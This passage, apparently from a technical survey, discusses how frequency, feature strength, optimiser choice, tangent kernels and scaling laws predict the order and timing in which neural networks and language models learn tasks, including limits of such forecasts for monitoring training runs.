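Frequency alone can't predict which tasks a network learns first, since a common task may be much more complicated than a rare one. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) combines frequency and complexity in a simplified model. A network learns a mixture of tasks, and task $k$ supplies a fraction $\pi_k$ of the examples. Each task depends on several features, which are directions in the input. The strength $\lambda_{k,j}$ of feature $j$ is the squared error that remains on task $k$ if the network ignores that feature. All tasks share one hidden layer of $N$ neurons, but each has its own output weights, and different tasks use perpendicular features.

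The layer has room for only $N$ features. Leaving out a feature adds $\lambda_{k,j}$ to the error on its task, which makes up a fraction $\pi_k$ of the examples, so it adds

$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

to the average loss. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility. The average loss is the sum of the utilities of all the missing features, so the best network keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility.

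Suppose 70% of the examples come from task A, which depends on four features, and 30% come from task B, which depends on one. Each task has a total strength of 1.

| Feature | Frequency of task | Strength | Utility | Narrowest network that keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, only feature | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 neuron |
| A, first feature | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 2 neurons |
| A, second feature | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 3 neurons |
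| A, third feature | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 4 neurons |
| A, fourth feature | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 5 neurons |

A network with one neuron learns the rarer task completely but does not learn the more common one. A network needs four neurons to remove 90% of the error on task A.

A linearised version would on average learn task A faster. All input directions vary equally in this model, so only frequency would matter under the speed law.

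The theorem ranks features by which ones a network of a given width keeps after training, not by when the network learns them. If the hidden layer has room for every feature, the network keeps them all, and the theorem gives no order. Huang and colleagues expect a network that learns in separate steps, as networks started from very small weights do, to learn features in the same order, but they don't prove this.

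Tests of the theorem used mixtures of 32 tasks. In the simplest version, every task had one feature of equal strength, and the frequency of the $k$-th task was proportional to $1/k^2$, so the rarest task made up only 0.06% of the examples. A network with $N$ neurons should retain exactly the $N$ most common tasks, and networks with 1 to 64 neurons did so almost perfectly. The rule also predicted the remaining loss well when tasks had several features.

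When the tasks differed in complexity, frequency alone no longer predicted the right order. The third feature of the rarest task was learned before weaker features of more common tasks, as its utility predicted. But the most common tasks were also the simplest, so the experiment didn't test whether a rare, simple task can be learned before a common, complicated one, as task B is in the example.

### Rare tasks in real language models

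Huang and colleagues then pretrained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of an artificial task into the text at a controlled rate, from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Each of 100 unrelated tokens was assigned a different hidden number from 0 to 99. In one task, the model had to say which of two tokens had the smaller number, and in the other, it had to add the two numbers, wrapping around at 100. The researchers kept half of the 10,000 possible examples for testing, so a model could not succeed just by memorising the training examples.

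Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. A given model learned the comparison task sooner in runs where it was more frequent. The task's place in the learning order relative to two arithmetic tasks that occur naturally in the text also matched their estimated frequencies.

These runs test only the part of the rule about frequency. Huang and colleagues did not vary strength, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. The experiment also covers only three tasks, one inserted and two natural, far fewer than the suite of 91. Nobody has estimated the utilities of those 91 tasks, so the rule has not yet been used to predict the order in which models learn them.

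A model can learn two tasks with the same utility to different degrees if their examples are spaced differently. In one set of runs, the comparison task had the same overall frequency in every run, but its examples came either one per batch or in groups of up to 100, with correspondingly long gaps between groups. The model learned the task less well when the gaps were long.

Updates for common tasks overwrite what the network has learned about a rare one. In a simplified network with a single neuron, each common example shrinks the neuron's alignment with the rare task by a factor of $1-2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For $\eta=0.01$, the neuron keeps 82% of its alignment after 10 common examples but only 13% after 100. A larger network has room to represent the common tasks fully, and once it does, their gradients become small and stop overwriting the rare task.

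### Why rare skills need not come much later

Michaud and colleagues proposed a forerunner of this approach, the quantisation model, in 2023. It treats a language model's abilities as separate units, or quanta, that the model learns in the order that reduces its loss fastest. If the $k$-th skill occurs with frequency proportional to $1/k^2$ and all skills are equally valuable when they occur, the skills beyond the first $n$ contribute a loss roughly proportional to $1/n$. Learning ten times as many skills then cuts this loss to about a tenth. The total loss falls smoothly even if the model learns each skill suddenly. However, the quantisation model treats skills as independent, so it can't explain why a language model would learn a composite skill only after its components. The quanta that researchers extract from trained models also often don't correspond to recognisable skills.

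Under the speed law, a skill that is ten times rarer should take ten times as long to learn. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long. The network made rapid progress on it only after finishing the more common task, a pattern they call the domino effect.

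In a simplified model of the tenfold delay, each skill has its own direction in the space of weights. A skill's level, from 0 to 1, is the distance the weights have moved along that direction. Because skill levels are linear in the weights, the model is in effect a linearised network, and gradient descent on it produces the full tenfold delay.

The delay shrinks under sign descent, a simple optimizer related to Adam that changes every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. As long as the common skill has a much larger gradient, it determines nearly all the signs, and the rare skill makes little progress. Once the common skill is learned, its gradient vanishes, and the rare skill determines the signs and advances at full speed, however rare it is.

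Ziming Liu and colleagues condense this into an equation for the part $u_i$ of skill $i$ that the network has yet to learn:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{p_iu_i}{\sum_j p_ju_j+N_0},$$

where $p_i$ is the skill's frequency, $\eta$ sets the overall speed and $N_0$ stands for wasted effort. The skills compete for a limited total rate of progress, and each gets a share in proportion to its gradient. Solving the equation for two skills with $N_0=0$ gives the following times for the rarer skill to reach 90%, relative to the commoner one:

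| Frequencies | Gradient descent | Competition for progress |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 9 | 1.7 |
| 99% and 1% | 99 | 2.1 |

The equation implies that $u_i^{1/p_i}$ is equal for all skills at every moment, so a more frequent skill is always further along, and the order is the same in both columns. In their simulations, Adam fell between gradient descent and sign descent. Developers commonly train language models with Adam or its variants, so a skill's rarity may be a better guide to its place in the order than to the length of the delay.

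### Earlier training on formal logic

A ranking based only on the text leaves out what the network learned before training on that text. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million weights to supply the next step of a derivation, using 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic logic. They then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text and compared it with a model trained on the same text from random weights.

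Cheng and colleagues tested both models on 17 tasks from the suite of Emmy Liu and colleagues. The model that began with logic reached an average accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the other model, and finished at 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the other. The choice of tasks slightly favours the model that began with logic, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with some kind of symbolic training had reached 80%.

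The overall loss hardly reflected the difference. Another model, trained first on sequences of matching brackets, ended with the same perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) as the logic model, but scored only 80.3% on the tasks. Starting with logic helped most clearly with word forms, reading comprehension and composites. Such uneven gains could change the learning order, but the category averages don't show whether they did. A rule based only on frequency and strength in the text would predict the same order for both models.

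### Tangent kernels and language skills

A tangent kernel computed at the start of training on text could reflect such differences, because it depends on the starting weights. But no published study appears to have used a tangent kernel to rank language-model skills and compared that ranking with the measured order in which models learn them during pretraining.

Such a test should compare a composite skill whose components the model learns early with a simpler skill that does not build on others, because staircase functions suggest that a fixed kernel gets the order of such pairs wrong.

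The nearest measurement in language models is of how training on one skill affects another. In *Learning Beyond Pattern Matching?*, Guo, Didolkar and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with about 7 billion weights on one arithmetic skill, such as addition, and measured the change in the probability of correct answers on another, such as subtraction. This resembles a tangent kernel between skills, but it uses a round of fine-tuning instead of an infinitesimal step. Training on different skills often produced similar changes, which suggests that the models were mainly adapting to the format of the questions. The models had already finished pretraining, so the measurements don't show the order in which the skills first appeared.

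The evidence that a kernel can predict the learning order is better for transformers trained on artificial data. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) studied a task in which each input contains several pairs $(x_i,y_i)$, followed by a new $x$. Each $x$ is a list of numbers, and a hidden linear rule relates it to a number $y$. The model has to infer the rule and predict the new $y$. The training data use only a limited set of rules, so a model can either learn to infer any rule or memorise the ones it has seen.

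The researchers predicted three stages of learning from the kernel's eigenfunctions. The kernel first uses the average of the training rules. It then learns a third-degree polynomial that multiplies each $y_i$ by the inner product of $x_i$ with the new $x$, which also works for new rules. Finally, it learns higher-degree polynomials that pull its answers towards the training rules, so its error on new rules rises again. A network with fixed features went through all three stages. Its error on new rules fell between roughly 100,000 and a million examples and began to rise after about 10 million.

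The higher-degree terms depend on how far the set of training rules departs from a bell curve. Turnbull and Simon therefore trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 rules that differed mainly in their fourth-order statistics, because the first memorising term depends on these statistics when the sets are symmetrical. Transformers began to memorise later when the statistics were weaker, and the transformer kept generalising for the whole run when they were zero. The kernel predicted this, even though transformers learn features and these were trained with Adam. Turnbull and Simon leave the corresponding question for natural language to future work.

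## What a ranking can and cannot forecast

If a simplified model correctly ranks task A ahead of task B, a network will learn A first. The ranking alone doesn't show when the network will learn either task, how accurate it will become, or whether it will ever learn B. Forecasting those also requires measurements. The order can depend on how much data the network gets.

### From an order to a date

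Suppose a kernel predicts that task A takes 1 unit of time and task B takes 100, and a real network learns A after 1,000 steps. If learning time is proportional to the kernel's prediction, as in lazy training, the network will learn B after 100,000 steps. If learning time grows with the square root of the prediction, as Karkada and colleagues measured for networks that learn features, it will learn B after only 10,000. The network learns A first either way, so confirming the order doesn't show which estimate is right.

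Timing the network on B as well would determine the power. If B takes 3,000 steps, a tenfold rise in predicted time triples the real time, and the forecast for C is 9,000 steps. But extrapolation magnifies small errors. If B takes 3,600 steps instead, 20% more, the forecast for C rises by 44%, to about 13,000. The forecast also assumes that C follows the same rule as A and B, which would be false if C were the last term of a staircase function.

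A ranking can support some forecasts even without dates. If it reliably places task B before task C, a network that can't yet do B can't do C either. But it doesn't guarantee that the network will ever learn C, because a ranking can list ten tasks even if the network only ever learns four of them.

### Learning curves that cross

Suppose the test error after $n$ examples is $n^{-0.5}$ on task A and $3n^{-0.8}$ on task B.

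| Examples | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 39 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.012 |

The curves cross where $n^{0.3}=3$, at about 39 examples. If "learned" means an error of 0.2, the network learns A first, from 25 examples against 30 for B, but if it means an error of 0.05, the network learns B first, from about 170 examples against 400 for A. A ranking from a small experiment would therefore be wrong for a large one. Vyas and colleagues cite this kind of reversal as a reason to compare models by the slopes of their learning curves instead of their errors at one dataset size.

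Measured slopes vary enough for crossings to be a practical concern. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020), in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, quote exponents of 0.3 to 0.5 for classifying ImageNet photographs and 0.06 to 0.09 for language modelling. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the error by at least half for ImageNet but by only 13% to 19% for language modelling. These two errors are in different units, so a crossing point between their curves would be meaningless. But if two tasks measured on the same scale differed this much in slope, the one with the steeper curve would eventually have the lower error, however high its error was at the start.

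For a fixed kernel, the slope of the learning curve is predictable. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard theory, in which difficulty depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall and how smooth the target is relative to the kernel. If the target's energy along the $i$-th eigenfunction is proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, the energy beyond the first $n$ eigenfunctions is proportional to $n^{-a}$, and the error after $n$ examples is roughly proportional to $n^{-a}$ too.

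Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, estimated this exponent from training data alone and compared it with the measured one. They used tangent kernels of ResNets, both at random starting weights and after pretraining on ImageNet:

| Task | Starting weights | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10 | pretrained | 0.181 | 0.162 |
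| CIFAR-100 | random | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | pretrained | 0.128 | 0.124 |

With estimates this good, one could forecast where two kernel learning curves will cross before collecting the data. The real networks' curves may cross somewhere else or not at all, because the networks' kernels change during training.

### How a wide spread of tasks inflates agreement

A high rank correlation may reflect the choice of tasks more than the quality of the predictions. Suppose the natural logarithm of each task's learning time equals its predicted value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A typical prediction is then wrong by a factor of about 1.6. If the predicted values follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the correlation between predicted and actual values is

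$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+0.5^2}}.$$

| Standard deviation of predicted difficulty | Correlation | Pairs of tasks in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.89 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 35% |

Spearman's rho is nearly the same, at 0.97, 0.89 and 0.43. The predictions are equally accurate in every row, and only the tasks differ.

Researchers often build families of tasks that span a wide range of eigenvalues, which makes any relationship with learning time easier to see. The eight polynomials in the earlier example with three directions have predicted learning times from 1 to 500, and the logarithms of those times have a standard deviation of about 1.9. A rank correlation of 0.97 on such a family would be strong evidence that eigenvalues matter, but weak evidence that they can order two tasks of similar difficulty, which is often the practical question. Under feature learning, the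 square-root law halves the spread of the logarithms, so the same random error would lower the correlation from 0.97 to 0.89.

It would help if researchers reported the typical error in log time alongside the rank correlation. This error doesn't depend on which other tasks are in the set, and readers can use it to calculate the chance of ordering a particular pair correctly. With an independent error of 0.5 on each task, that chance is 72% if the predicted times differ by a factor of 1.5, 84% for a factor of 2, and over 99.9% for a factor of 10.

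### Predicting a network's error from its kernel

In theory, a kernel can predict a network's actual error if the network is wide enough. Li and colleagues describe a theorem that says this for two-layer ReLU networks trained on squared error.

The necessary width may be far beyond what is practical. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) examined a condition that guarantees fast convergence for natural gradient descent, a more elaborate training method. The condition limits how much the network's gradients may change near the starting weights, and very wide networks should meet it. A two-layer network with 16 training examples did not meet it even at a width of ten million. A wide ResNet with 400 photographs missed the limit by many orders of magnitude, and more data made the result worse. The condition is sufficient for fast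 training but not necessary, so these networks lose the guarantee but may still train quickly.

Wenger and colleagues also tested advice based on the kernel theory. In one set of problems, a network repeatedly chose between options it knew to be good and options it was unsure about. Following the theory's formula led to so much exploration that the results were often no better than random choice, and making the network ten times as wide did not help. In another test, wide ResNets learned several tasks in sequence. The theory predicts that wider networks forget earlier tasks less. This was true when training on each task was short, but not when the networks were trained to high accuracy. None of these experiments ranked tasks by difficulty, so they are evidence against using the kernel for absolute predictions but not against the orders it predicts.

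Widening a network can also move its error closer to its kernel's by making the network less accurate. Vyas and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 4,000 pictures of dogs and horses and found that the error fell with width at first, then rose towards that of the infinitely wide kernel.

Calibrating the kernel at one dataset size doesn't make its predictions accurate at other sizes, because the network's error falls at a different rate as data is added. Vyas and colleagues measured exponents of 0.307 for the network and 0.185 for its starting kernel. If both had an error of 20% at 1,000 examples, the network's error at a million examples would be 2.4%, while the kernel's would be 5.6%. The network's exponent also depends on training settings that don't affect the kernel. It was 0.262 at a tenth of the usual learning rate and 0.333 at three times the usual rate.

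On some tasks, a network and its kernel diverge suddenly as the number of training examples grows. Göring and colleagues compared fully connected networks with their kernels on staircase functions and on functions of a few hidden directions. The two had similar errors up to about 1,000 examples, after which the network's error was orders of magnitude lower. A calibration on 500 examples would have looked excellent but failed on larger training sets. Changes in the kernel wouldn't have been a dependable warning. On the staircase functions, the kernel changed more with true labels than with shuffled ones once there were about 3,000 examples. But rescaling the network's output removed this difference and hardly affected test error.

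Absolute predictions are better for pretrained networks. Wei and colleagues used generalised cross-validation, an old statistical formula that estimates the test error of kernel regression without any test data:

$$\text{predicted test error}=\frac{\text{training error}}{\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p}{p+\lambda_i}\Big)^2}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $\lambda_i$ are the kernel's eigenvalues on those examples, and $p$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The bracket is smaller when the model can fit its training labels more freely. If the bracket is 0.2, the formula predicts a test error 25 times the training error. Over 90% of the predictions were within 9% of the true value, across a wide range of dataset sizes and penalties.

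This is the squared error of the kernel, though, not of the fine-tuned network. Wei and colleagues also compared how often the two misclassified new images:

| Task | Network | Fine-tuned network's error | Kernel's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| Flowers-102 (types of flower) | ResNet-50 | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Food-101 (types of dish) | ResNet-101 | 15.3% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 15.9% | 19.0% |

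The kernel's error is between 1.2 and 1.6 times the network's. Applying the CIFAR-10 ratio to CIFAR-100 would predict an error of 12.2% for the fine-tuned network, but the true error is 15.9%. This small set of tasks also illustrates how spread affects the ranking. The kernel clearly separates the two easy tasks from the two hard ones, but it reverses Food-101 and CIFAR-100, on which the fine-tuned networks differ by only 0.6 percentage points. Each task had a different ResNet, so this isn't a clean comparison of tasks.

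### Predicting the test scores of larger language models

Developers of language models usually forecast with scaling laws instead of kernels. They fit a formula to the results of small models and use it to predict the results of larger ones. This works well for the overall loss but is less reliable for downstream tasks, which test particular skills.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 downstream tasks. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate. The pattern also depended on the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that offered more answer choices.

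Even the order can depend on how one measures progress. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on a conversational question-answering test at a given loss. With the same models and test scores, RedPajama looked better when they measured the loss on C4, and C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

Better methods may make more tasks predictable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues report in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy well if the ratio of training tokens to weights stays fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues instead that no simple formula fits every task. It trains a neural network to forecast accuracy from earlier scores and the losses on individual tokens, because averaging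 those losses hides useful information.

It can be hard to forecast whether one model design will overtake another at larger scales, as a comparison of two transformer designs shows. Transformers contain normalisation layers, which keep signals at a stable size. The "pre-norm" design puts these layers before each block of computation, and the "post-norm" design puts them after it. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million and 34 million weights and checked them on models with 134 million. Pre-norm did better over this range. Whether it stays ahead depends on the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. If each design has its own irreducible error, the fitted curves eventually cross and post-norm does better, but pre-norm keeps its advantage if both have the same one.

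Results from small models can't determine the floor, because those models are still too far from it. Estimates from different samples of runs agreed closely near the observed data but gave very different floors. An accurate scaling law required trying 256 combinations of training settings at each model size; 4 or 16 did not produce a reliable one. Forecasting which of two skills will eventually be stronger calls for the same caution, because it also involves comparing two floors.

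### Forecasting and monitoring a training run

A forecast is most convincing when its makers publish it before they know the outcome. In spring 2026, the Marin team published one for a model with 129 billion weights, 16 billion of which are active at a time. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 before training began, and that the finished model achieved a lower loss. The team needed a scaling law calibrated on actual losses to make this prediction, which didn't cover the order in which the model would learn skills.

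Forecasts can also start from a run already in progress. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), one can generally estimate a language model's final loss about a third of the way through training. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave several general-purpose language models the early part of training runs and asked them to predict later scores. None did better overall than assuming that the latest score would never change. On flat stretches, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly predicted a noticeable improvement in 81% of its answers and Claude Opus 5 in 85%, compared with 25% for LC-PFN, a network built to extrapolate learning curves.

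*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested how well language models could predict benchmark scores from descriptions of the experiments. Their absolute predictions were poor, but they gave useful information about which benchmarks would be harder, even for results published after their training data ended. A research team could use such a ranking to decide which benchmarks to run first, since that decision doesn't need exact scores. The tangent kernel has similar uses, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) mentions studies of transfer learning and searches for good network designs. A search only has to rank the best designs near the top, but kernels computed before training have sometimes ranked networks badly.

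Liu and colleagues measured when language models learn 91 small tasks. They suggest that developers could use these tasks during pretraining to check whether a model is acquiring skills ahead of or behind schedule. The paper doesn't test this. It reports that models learn the tasks in a stable order, but a schedule also needs times, and those varied between models. Their method for predicting learning curves wouldn't supply the times either, because it smooths each curve using scores from neighbouring checkpoints, including later ones that a live monitor wouldn't have yet.

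A developer could calibrate a schedule by recording the loss at which each skill appears in small runs and looking for the skill at the same loss in a large run. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have similar capabilities when their losses are equal, and they found the same on several tasks in their own experiments. The developer would need to recalibrate the schedule for new training data.

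The developer would also need to know how much normal runs vary. If each of 91 skills had a 5% chance of falling outside its expected range when nothing was wrong, the monitor would raise an average of about 4.5 false alarms per run. A skill learned out of order is informative only if such reversals are rare in normal runs, and they will be common among skills of similar difficulty.

### Which of two behaviours comes first

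A ranking might also help predict whether a network will learn a wanted behaviour before an unwanted one, such as recognising a bird by its shape before relying on the background. Researchers can compute the alignment score for both behaviours at the starting weights, but only if they can write each one as a target function in advance. Lim and colleagues did not write such functions for the shortcuts in their photographs.

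To turn two scores into a forecast, a developer must calibrate them on earlier pairs of behaviours trained with the same optimiser, since Muon can reverse the order that gradient descent produces. The developer must also fix an accuracy threshold and check whether either behaviour builds on simpler skills, as in a staircase. Suppose the calibration again gives an error of 0.5 in log time, and the predicted times are 10,000 steps for the wanted behaviour and 30,000 for the unwanted one. The wanted behaviour then has about a 94% chance of coming first. But the model will probably have learned both behaviours after 50,000 steps, and may have learned neither after 5,000.

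Stopping training as soon as the network passes a test for the wanted behaviour would avoid the need to predict when that will happen, but the network may learn the two behaviours partly at the same time. Under the speed law, if a network learns one pattern three times as fast as another, it has removed 54% of the error on the slower pattern by the time it has removed 90% on the faster one. With a tenfold difference in speed, it has still removed 21%. Networks that start from very small weights learn patterns more separately, so there can be much more time to stop between two patterns even when the order is the same.
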